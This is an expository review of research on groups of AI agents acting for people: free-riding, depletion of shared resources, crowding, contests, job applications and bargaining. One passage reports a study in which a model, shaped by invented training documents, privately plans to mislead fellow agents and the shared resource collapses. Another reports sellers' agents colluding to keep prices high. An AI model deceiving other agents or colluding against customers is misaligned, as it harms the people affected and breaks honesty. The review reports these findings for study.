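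The simulation leaves out most of what people use to solve such problems. The agents cannot talk, sign contracts or recognise someone who cheated them before, and no law fines free-riders or taxes everyone to repair the road. The simulated users care only about earnings and know what others earn, while real users may be loyal to a brand, find switching a nuisance, or dislike having a selfish agent. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risks and of differences between models, not as a forecast. In theory, large anonymous groups would drift towards free-riding anyway. The simulation adds evidence that groups of programs written by current models do so too, even when the models are asked for altruism in half the prompts.

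### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure in such cases. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Control fails when an agent doesn't serve its principal, and cooperation fails when agents serve their principals but work badly together. Either failure can come from the agents' goals (alignment) or their abilities (capability), which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

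| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How much of the attainable payoff an agent secures, given what the others do |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match each other | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible total |

Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's alignment with its principal by comparing the payoffs the two assign to every outcome. They put both sets of payoffs on a common scale, calculate the distance *d* between them, and score alignment as 1 − *d*/2. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. To measure alignment among the agents, they use the distance of each agent's payoffs from the average across all agents, giving more weight to agents with more at stake.

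If an agent could get its principal between $0 and $10, given what the others do, and it gets $7, its individual capability is 0.7. In the road fund, each neighbour gets $1 in equilibrium and $2 in the best outcome. If the agents can be relied on to get the neighbours an average of $1.60 each, their collective capability is 0.6.

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much principals lose compared with the best possible total. The full formula adds up the losses from misaligned agents, from agents' individual mistakes and from poor cooperation, plus a term for agents that give some principals' interests too much weight. If control is perfect and all interests count equally, only the loss from poor cooperation remains:

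average loss per principal ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (best average payoff − average payoff in the worst equilibrium)

For the road fund, the most that can be lost is (1 − collective capability) × $1, so agents with no collective capability can lose the whole dollar, however faithfully each one serves its principal. Sourbut and colleagues also construct a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which perfect control leads to almost the worst possible total.

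Even principals who want nearly the same thing can get a bad outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. If both name $5, each receives $5, but a player who switches to $4 receives $6. By the same reasoning, $3 is the better choice against $4, and $2 against $3, so two perfectly rational agents receive $2 each. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the list of possible numbers gets longer, the players' interests become almost identical, yet the equilibrium remains at the lowest number.

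Giving people better control of their agents can also lower the group's total payoff. Suppose the four neighbours start with crude agents that always pay into the road fund, whatever their principals want. Everyone gets $2. One neighbour then switches to an agent that follows instructions and keeps the dollar, which raises that neighbour's payoff to $2.50 and lowers the other three to $1.50 each. The second neighbour to switch goes from $1.50 to $2, the third from $1 to $1.50, and the last from $0.50 to $1. Each switch earns the neighbour who makes it 50 cents and costs the other three $1.50 between them. Once all four have switched, each agent serves its principal perfectly, but each neighbour has only $1, and nobody gains by being the only one to switch back.

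More often, better control probably helps. In Sourbut and colleagues' main example, two self-driving cars both take the motorway and get in each other's way, although one passenger would rather go along the seafront. The passengers' payoffs add up to 5, but would add up to 10 if that passenger's car took the seafront road. In randomly generated games, the total also rose on average with each of the four measures. But people's interests don't clash much in many of these games, and nobody knows how common social dilemmas will be among the tasks people give their agents.

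A developer who tests one agent at a time will not notice the problem, because each obedient agent in the road fund would pass the test. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that researchers should study whole populations of agents, because agents that serve their own users competently can still produce inefficient results together.

### Agreements between agents

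One reply is that agents could change these games by committing their principals' money in advance, since bargaining takes them so little effort. The four neighbours' agents might agree that anyone who keeps the dollar pays 60 cents to the others. A selfish agent would then contribute, because keeping the dollar would gain it 50 cents but lose it 60. With 64 neighbours, the penalty would have to be more than 97 cents, which is still feasible.

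Getting everyone to sign is harder. If 63 households sign and contribute, the one that stays out gets $2.97 instead of $2. The households could make the contract take effect only if all 64 sign, but then any one of them can hold out, as in the developer example.

Tewolde and colleagues tested several such arrangements on the six models that had mostly chosen selfishly. In one, agents could let a mediator decide for them. The mediator was a set of published rules, which might cooperate only if everyone else had also handed over their decision. In another, agents could sign contracts that required payments for particular actions. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. On the scale below, 0% means everyone acts selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperates.

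| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| Single game, no agreements | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The lower figure for reputation comes from the version in which agents received more information, including how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population that gradually moves to whichever models earn the most. The result fell to 2% without agreements, but rose to 99% or more with repeated games, mediators or contracts. Imitation spread cooperation under these rules because they rewarded it, whereas in the simulation by Willis and colleagues it spread selfish agents.

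Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, also found that agents can do better with contracts they negotiate themselves than with ordinary trading. In their game, agents bargain and move towards a goal, so one side often gives something up well before it benefits.

These results make a good case for binding agreements in small groups. But Tewolde and colleagues' games had only two or three players, and the experimenters' software enforced every contract perfectly. Willis and colleagues tested much larger groups, but without contracts. So it is still unclear whether agents could keep 64 strangers to an agreement, especially if someone has to check who broke it. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that their arrangements make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract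 and act selfishly.

### Shared resources that can run out

Renewable resources are a harder test for agents, because overuse today leaves less for everyone later. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model each had to keep one household supplied with electricity. The households had their own batteries and shared a reserve that regrew fastest when half full. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to preserve the reserve. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all preserved it when it could regrow as fast as the households needed. All three ran it down when the households' needs exceeded its fastest possible regrowth by 20%. Its average level over the 24 rounds was then 39% to 58% below the level at which it regrew fastest.

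The agents could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or sharing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that even purely self-interested households would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. So the agents seem to have served their own households badly as well as the group, and more foresight might have helped even without any agreement.

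People can do better at this kind of task. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and groups of AI agents harvested apples from trees that stop regrowing if players pick them bare. The AI groups used up the apples within 250 steps. The researchers then gave only the human groups a harder version with slower regrowth, and they kept the trees alive for 1,000 steps. Being able to communicate made little difference to how well the people preserved the trees. The comparison is a year old, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that the agents needed more than a way to communicate.

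In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round. In one version the agents could only talk, while in the other they could also propose laws, written as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models, at three levels of scarcity.

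| Fish supply | Runs in which nobody starved, talk only | Runs in which nobody starved, talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough on average | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake, the fish could replace up to 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35, yet the agents failed almost half the time with talk alone. Laws seem to have helped, but the evidence is weak because the *p*-value rose from 0.035 to 0.21 when Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

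When there was too little fish for five, the agents could still avoid starvation by removing a member early. They often proposed laws to do this but rarely passed them. Rehm then showed agents the same law in two forms. When a preview named the member the law would remove, 8% of agents voted for it, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. They also voted mostly in their own interest. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, supported 85% of its own removal laws if the preview named another agent and 3% if the preview named the model itself.

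A common treasury of 100 units worked better, raising the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All five agents remained in 10 of the 11 successful runs. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the money, but this was much easier for them than choosing a victim. Binding votes may therefore help most where a group can compensate those who would otherwise lose.

Communication also gives a dishonest agent more influence. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents about why people use AI assistants. A copy whose documents described users as mostly exploitative then joined four ordinary agents in managing a shared resource. All 15 of these groups exhausted the resource before the 12 simulated months ended, and in every run the added agent had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When the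 added agent's documents described users as mostly helpful, 14 of 15 groups kept the resource. The results suggest that four agents that normally manage well may not withstand one that lies to them, but they don't show how common such agents would be, because Kumar and colleagues created the harmful agent deliberately.

Agreements that work well for their members can also harm outsiders. In market simulations described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), sellers' agents began to keep prices high together without being told to. They had solved their own social dilemma, since each seller would have gained by undercutting the others, but their customers paid higher prices as a result. In another simulation, agents competing for cheap computing time sometimes favoured each other and left the rest waiting. Telling agents to behave fairly or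 not to collude was often not enough when the simulation's rules didn't enforce it.

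## Crowding and competition for things in short supply

A fishery or an energy reserve can grow back if agents take less from it. But a restaurant has the same number of tables on Friday however people's agents ask for them, and a job vacancy goes to one applicant. Agents can still affect how well people do in these cases. If requests take almost no effort, they can cause crowding, which overloads a fixed capacity or leaves part of it unused because everyone asks for the same part. In a contest, people spend money and effort to outrank each other for a prize that stays the same size.

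### Why similar agents crowd each other

The standard example of crowding is the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, in which 100 people want to go to a bar with 60 seats. Each person should go if they expect empty seats and stay home if they expect a crowd. If all 100 make the same forecast, it will be wrong, because they will all go when they expect empty seats and all stay home when they expect a crowd. Arthur simulated people who each had a few rules of thumb for predicting attendance and used whichever had worked best so far. Average attendance settled at 60. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) explains that this result depends on people making different forecasts.

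Attendance can average 60 even when many nights are bad. If each of 100 people independently has a 60% chance of going, attendance typically differs from 60 by about five. A correlation of *r* between any two people's choices multiplies the variance of attendance by 1 + 99*r*, so a correlation of only 0.1 raises the typical difference to about 16. Agents that run on the same model and read the same information may well make correlated choices.

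### Seven agents and a shared resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve one to six of them, depending on the experiment. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back, like a driver deciding whether to head for a charging station. Each agent used a small language model to forecast how many agents would try next, based on the numbers from recent rounds. Each agent also had a setting for how far to follow or go against the forecast. In some versions the agents adjusted this setting as they learned what worked, and in one of these they also formed groups with similar settings. Johnson compared them with agents that chose at random, independently of each other, with the odds set so that average demand matched capacity.

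When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, populations that combined different models with learning overloaded the resource more often than the coin-flippers did. When there were more places, these populations hardly ever overloaded it, while coin-flippers would still do so in about 35% of rounds. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

The learning agents that could form groups usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. If three agents try for a place at the same time, they are too many for two places but fit into four. Identical models that learned did worst when places were scarce, because all seven could make the same choice at once. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software, but that with five stations it should invest in diverse models that learn.

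When the resource had room for only one agent, the agents that could learn and form groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Agents that each tried at random, with a probability of one in seven, would have overloaded it in about 26%. Some of Johnson's agents still won 84.2% of rounds, which he describes as individuals profiting while the system fails. But his scoring also gives a point to an agent that holds back in an overloaded round. An agent could get the single place only in the 8.5% of rounds that were not overloaded, so nearly all these wins came from staying away, which would leave the agent's owner with an uncharged car.

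The models were also tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and included GPT-2, from 2019. Johnson chose them because small devices can run them without an internet connection, but Muse and Dots use far more capable models in the cloud. The coin-flippers also had an advantage because Johnson set their odds to match the capacity.

### Crowding with larger models

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models. When four agents competed for two places, larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%. This is only weak evidence that intelligence caused the overload, because the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities the researchers gave the agents.

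Those personalities had a large effect on crowding. Three "optimistic" agents competing for one place overloaded it in 89% of rounds, while three "risk-averse" ones did so in 25%, about the same as if each had tried at random with a one-in-three chance (26%). But restraint could disadvantage the agent that showed it. Across all the experiments, which lasted up to 100 rounds, the longest losing streak averaged 73.5 rounds for the group of agents that asked least often. A person who tells an agent to be considerate may therefore end up with nothing if other people's agents are pushier.

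Models from late 2026 still crowd each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each had one last chance to run a job on one of two servers. The larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller for two. All nine had just seen a record showing that the larger server was working again after a failure, and they couldn't see each other's choices. Eight jobs could finish if, for example, seven agents chose the larger server and two chose the smaller.

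Four of the five models sent nearly every request to the larger server, so the smaller server stood idle and about six jobs finished. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to the smaller one and finished 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking the larger server, they would have finished 7.40 jobs on average.

Selfishness doesn't explain this result. If the other eight agents all choose the larger server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of a place there but is certain of one on the smaller server, so even an agent that cares only about its own job should switch. Telling agents how many others were competing didn't reliably help either. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose the larger server every time.

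Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. The table shows how many of the eight possible jobs finished on average.

| | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

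In an earlier test, Sol had always avoided the smaller server when Sol's number was below 0.7 and usually chosen it when the number was higher. Agents with different numbers therefore spread out, while groups that shared a number moved together. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers.

More information can make crowding worse. In another test, both servers worked normally and 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to the larger server, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all went to the smaller server, and the eight that failed there all went back to the larger one. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the request counts, the agents finished their jobs sooner.

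The agents in these tests had identical instructions, apart from the numbers. Real personal agents know different things about the people they act for, which may spread their choices more. Crowding also matters less when there is spare capacity. With Luna and Haiku, the loss disappeared when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second chance to submit them. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents sharing a network's capacity tended to cooperate when they could.

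### A better model that everyone has

A more capable agent should be better at predicting what most others will choose, but this helps less if many other people have the same agent. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this with 11 agents that repeatedly chose one of two sides. Agents on the less popular side gained a point and the others lost one. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

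Suppose each weaker agent picks a particular side with probability ½ + *ε*, and each stronger agent notices this and picks the opposite side with probability *q*. A few stronger agents will tend to win. As their share of the population grows, they eventually turn the side they choose into the popular one. In a large population, this happens when their share reaches

2*ε* ÷ (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1)

Chong and colleagues estimated *ε* at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737 from the agents' behaviour. These values give a share of 14%, or between one and two of the 11 agents. A single Pro agent did earn 0.11 points per round more than the weaker agents. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents earned 0.33 points less than the weaker agents. A population of only Pro agents also lost more per round (0.40 points) than one of only Flash-Lite agents (0.26).

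This was a small pilot with one to three runs per setting, and the lone agent's advantage was within the range of chance. The reversal at six agents is also less surprising than it sounds, because six out of 11 is a majority, so if all six follow the same rule they lose, however good the rule is. But a shared rule may be realistic if most people end up with one of a few popular agents.

### Ticket and booking bots

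Simple bots already crowd out people who try to buy tickets by hand. New York's attorney general reported in 2016 that one bot had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute, despite a limit of four per customer. When tickets for Taylor Swift's tour went on presale in November 2022, Ticketmaster received 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. It blamed bots and fans without presale codes. In Britain, resellers have used bots to book driving-test appointments, which they then sell to learners for well above the official fee.

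Most of these bots work for resellers, whereas a personal agent would buy a ticket for someone who wants to see the concert. If agents displaced the resellers, fans might pay less, but they would still compete on speed. Suppose 1,000 fans want 100 tickets, and each has a 10% chance. If they all get agents that reload the page 50 times a second, each still has a 10% chance, and the seller has to handle far more traffic. Any fan who went without one would have almost no chance. Fees, purchase limits and laws against bots could change this.

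### Competing for a fixed prize

The ticket race is partly a contest, since the fastest buyers win. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of contests that shows how much people lose by competing. Suppose two people want a prize worth $100 to each of them. They spend $*x* and $*y* on winning it, for example on computing time for their agents, and neither gets this money back. If *a* and *b* measure how effective their agents are, the first person wins with probability

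*ax* ÷ (*ax* + *by*)

With equally effective agents, each person spends $25 in equilibrium. Another dollar would then raise either person's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth $1, so neither gains by spending more or less. Each wins half the time and is $25 better off on average. Together they spend $50, half the value of the prize.

| | Each person spends | Chances of winning | Net gains | Total net gain |
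|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | $25.00 | 50% and 50% | $25.00 and $25.00 | $50.00 |
| One agent twice as effective | $22.22 | 67% and 33% | $44.44 and $11.11 | $55.56 |
| Both agents twice as effective | $25.00 | 50% and 50% | $25.00 and $25.00 | $50.00 |

Doubling the effectiveness of both agents changes nothing, because the improvement cancels out of the formula. If only one agent's effectiveness doubles, its user gains $19.44 and the other person loses $13.89. Their combined payoff rises slightly because both people have less reason to spend when the contest is uneven. In this model, a more equal contest is therefore more wasteful.

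Now suppose the better agent costs an extra $10. The first person to buy it ends up with $34.44 instead of $25, and the other person has $11.11. The other person can raise this to $15 by buying one too, but then each has $15 instead of $25. This is the same kind of social dilemma as free-riding on a shared road, except that here people are worse off because they all spend.

Cheap agents can also attract more contestants. When *n* equally matched people compete for a $100 prize, each spends $100 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*² and gains $100 ÷ *n*², before counting the cost of entering. Ten people would together spend $90 and gain $1 each. If entering takes $4 worth of someone's time, five people only break even and a sixth has no reason to join. If agents reduce that cost to $1, ten people can enter, and they too only break even because the extra competition uses up the saving.

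### A precedent from arbitration

Lawyers are a useful precedent because they also act for one side, and when one side has a lawyer, the other can feel that it needs one too. Orley Ashenfelter, David Bloom and Gordon Dahl studied the effect of lawyers in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013). Their main evidence comes from public-sector wage disputes in New Jersey, where the union and the employer each made a final offer and an arbitrator had to choose one.

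A side that hired a lawyer did better if the other side had none. When both sides hired lawyers, the results were about the same as when neither did, but both had to pay. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl found similar incentives in disputes over dismissals and child custody. The parties chose whether to hire a lawyer, so the cases may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is close to what the Tullock model predicts for a better agent that costs $10.

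An AI agent costs far less than a lawyer, though, so the waste may be small when both sides have one. If the agent is free, people who could never have afforded a lawyer may at least catch up with those who could.

### AI-written job applications

A job vacancy can involve both crowding and a contest. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites data from the recruiting company Ashby showing that recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Filling a vacancy takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic, according to the job site Indeed. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said in September 2026 that people were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic. He also said that applicants now "look pretty similar" because they use AI to present what they think employers want, as reported in *LinkedIn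 CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026).

Employers have responded with AI of their own. In a 2025 survey by the consulting company Insight Global, 99% of hiring managers said they used AI in hiring. About 63% of American applicants have had an interview with an AI system, and 38% have abandoned an application because it involved one. Still, 49% of hiring managers say AI has improved the quality of candidates. It's hard to tell how much of the rise in applications is due to AI. Burleigh notes that American employers are hiring unusually few people, which would raise the number of applications per hire even without AI.

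The freelance marketplace Freelancer.com provides better evidence of how AI affects the applications themselves. In April 2023 it introduced a tool that wrote a cover letter for a particular job with one click, but offered it only on certain paid plans. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed more than 5 million applications from before and after the launch. They measured how well each letter matched the job description and whether the employer then contacted the applicant.

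The tool made letters match the job much better, especially for people who had previously sent generic ones. Employers then paid less attention to how well a letter matched. The link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Applicants who still wrote their own letters therefore lost some of the benefit because others used the tool, which is an externality. The weight employers gave to an applicant's reputation score rose by 22%, which probably favours established freelancers over newcomers.

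People with access to the tool may have received about 5% more replies, but Cui and colleagues do not consider this result robust. They found no change in the total number of people hired or in wages, which is roughly what one would expect when many applicants improve at once and the number of jobs stays the same.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate that, before AI, a letter better matched by one standard deviation was worth as much to employers as a $26 lower price. They then simulated a market in which writing takes no effort and letters carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, because workers could compete only on price and on what their profiles showed.

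The overall loss was small, at 1% of total surplus. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able people. Workers' surplus fell by 4%, even though they no longer had to spend time writing letters. The simulation is an extreme case, because real letters still carry some information. It also covers short freelance coding jobs on a site with an excess of applicants, and a bad permanent hire could cost an employer much more.

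### When extra effort is useful

In the Tullock model, effort only decides who wins, which can be too pessimistic. In the job market, writing a good letter took time, but it helped employers choose. Galdin and Silbert estimate that letters were quite closely related to ability (a correlation of 0.55), while the rest of a worker's profile predicted very little about ability. Effort in a contest is worthwhile if it improves the choice of winner by more than people spend. If two people spend $25 each, the improvement has to be worth more than $50.

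An agent can remove the useful part of the effort along with the tedious part. On Freelancer.com, most people who used an AI tool to draft application letters sent the drafts with little or no change. The same person was more likely to get an offer when they spent more time editing. Each standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average offer rate for applications written with the tool. Editing may have improved the letters, but people may also have spent longer on letters for jobs that suited them.

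Effort can also be useful if it directs people towards different things. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many matching platforms recommend the same "best" options to everyone, which leaves many people unmatched. An agent could learn more about what its principal wants, for example by noticing that a home buyer keeps preferring houses with large windows near a park. Suppose two renters compete for an apartment worth $100 to each of them, and each gains $25 after what they spend. If their agents discover that one of them would be just as happy with a vacant apartment nearby at the same rent, each can have a home worth $100 without a contest. This works only where tastes differ and there are enough places, so it would help renters with different needs much more than 1,000 fans who all want to see the same concert.

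## How a stronger agent gets a better deal

In bargaining, a better agent can win its principal a larger share of the surplus and may also close deals that a weaker agent would miss, whereas in a race for tickets it only changes who gets them. *Project Deal* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, measured both bargaining effects in a market for people's own belongings.

### A market for employees' belongings

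The market ran for a week in December 2025, with 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the workplace chat program Slack, without consulting anyone.

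Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market's deals would be carried out, and participants took a survey before learning which one it was or how the markets differed. It was an all-Opus market, in which the agents had agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

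Each person brought the same belongings and instructions to every market, and the models were assigned at random. Differences between Opus and Haiku are therefore unlikely to come from some people having better things to sell.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Estimated difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
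| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so Opus improved the price by 12% to 13% whether it was buying or selling. In the market that counted, participants averaged 5.4 deals each, including both purchases and sales. At about $2.50 a deal, the better model would be worth roughly $14 to each person, plus whatever they gained from the extra deals.

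A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle, for the same owner and to the same buyer, for $65. The Opus agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the repairs the bicycle needed and offered $55, and they agreed on the midpoint. Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby for $35 after asking for $40, while Opus asked for $60 and sold it for $65 after attracting several bidders. Anthropic picked these cases as illustrations, and the average effect was about a tenth of the $27 gap for the bicycle.

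Telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, which chance could explain (*p* = 0.275). Buyers who told their agents to be aggressive paid 56 cents more, which chance could also explain (*p* = 0.778). With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a dollar or two. Users' instructions have mattered more in some other experiments.

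Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Employees in six offices each offered a book, and the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The agents traded well but often knew too little about what people wanted, which limited how much their skill could help. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

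The size of the effects in *Project Deal* is less certain than their direction. The participants were volunteers who traded with colleagues using their employer's money, and no businesses took part. The prices come only from completed deals, and the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have been better at spotting good opportunities, in which case the estimates may overstate what they gained by bargaining. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger one gets better deals.

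Haiku users might otherwise have made some of the two extra deals per person that Opus users made, since everyone was trading the same items. The market that counted, where everyone had Opus, had 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three. Two of those three had a mix of models, so there is no sign that giving everyone Opus greatly increased the number of deals. The evidence is weak, though, because the third was also all-Opus.

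### A disadvantage that people may not notice

The survey asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals in all four markets from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, so people considered both almost perfectly balanced. They rated their satisfaction with the Opus deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

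Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (*p* = 0.345).

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The survey is consistent with this but too small to establish it. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred their Opus results, so the survey could have missed even a fairly common preference. People may also reasonably care more about getting a lamp they like than about saving $2.45 on it. Nobody had yet told the participants that their agents differed, and knowing this might have changed how they judged the deals.

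### Price effects of mismatched models

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models and much more expensive goods. Nine models bargained with each other over electronics, vehicles and real estate, each as both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

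The researchers measured the effect of a mismatch by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 cases in which every pairing below reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
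| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

A weak buyer's agent cost its principal about 2%, or $4 on a $200 purchase. A weak seller's agent cost its principal much more. Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe the last three rows as sellers earning 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so the percentage loss of profit could be far greater. Suppose a dealer pays $20,000 for a car and would normally sell it for $25,000. If the price falls by 14% to $21,500, the dealer's profit falls by 70%, from $5,000 to $1,500.

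The choice of seller's agent also mattered more than the choice of buyer's agent across the other pairings. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying. The two effects were about equal in *Project Deal*, so this imbalance may come from the set-up, in which both sides started from a known retail price. The average payment in the 39 cases was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties largely determine the last column.

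The nine models differ in many ways besides capability. Six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

### Opening prices and concessions

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 15,000 negotiations between five models to find what stronger agents do differently to get a better price. The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and they had up to ten rounds to agree. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. When a worthwhile deal was possible, it won an average of 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer across its completed deals with all five models. Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price.

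As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than the others, closing 55% of the remaining gap to its reservation price each round. Suppose two sellers would each accept as little as $40 for a bicycle. One follows roughly o3's approach, while the other starts lower and closes 50% of the gap each round.

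| | Opening price | After one concession | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at three times the limit, concedes 55% | $120 | $76 | $56.20 | $47.29 |
| Opens at twice the limit, concedes 50% | $80 | $60 | $50 | $45 |

The first seller concedes faster but still asks for more at every stage. If the buyer agrees after the second concession, the higher opening price earns the first seller an extra $6.20. A high opening price can also shift the buyer's idea of what is reasonable, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

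Buyers differed more in how fast they conceded than in their first offers. In each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offer by 67% of the gap between its last offer and the most it would pay, compared with 47% for o3. A buyer that starts at $45 and will pay up to $70 would reach $61.75 after one concession at Flash's pace, but only $56.75 at o3's. Flash won just 24% of the surplus as a buyer, and conceding faster didn't bring it more deals. It closed 86% of the worthwhile ones, compared with 98% for o3.

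Five models are too few to separate the effects of these habits from those of the models' other differences. Bergemann and colleagues had also advised every agent to open ambitiously and pace its concessions, so the tournament results may partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

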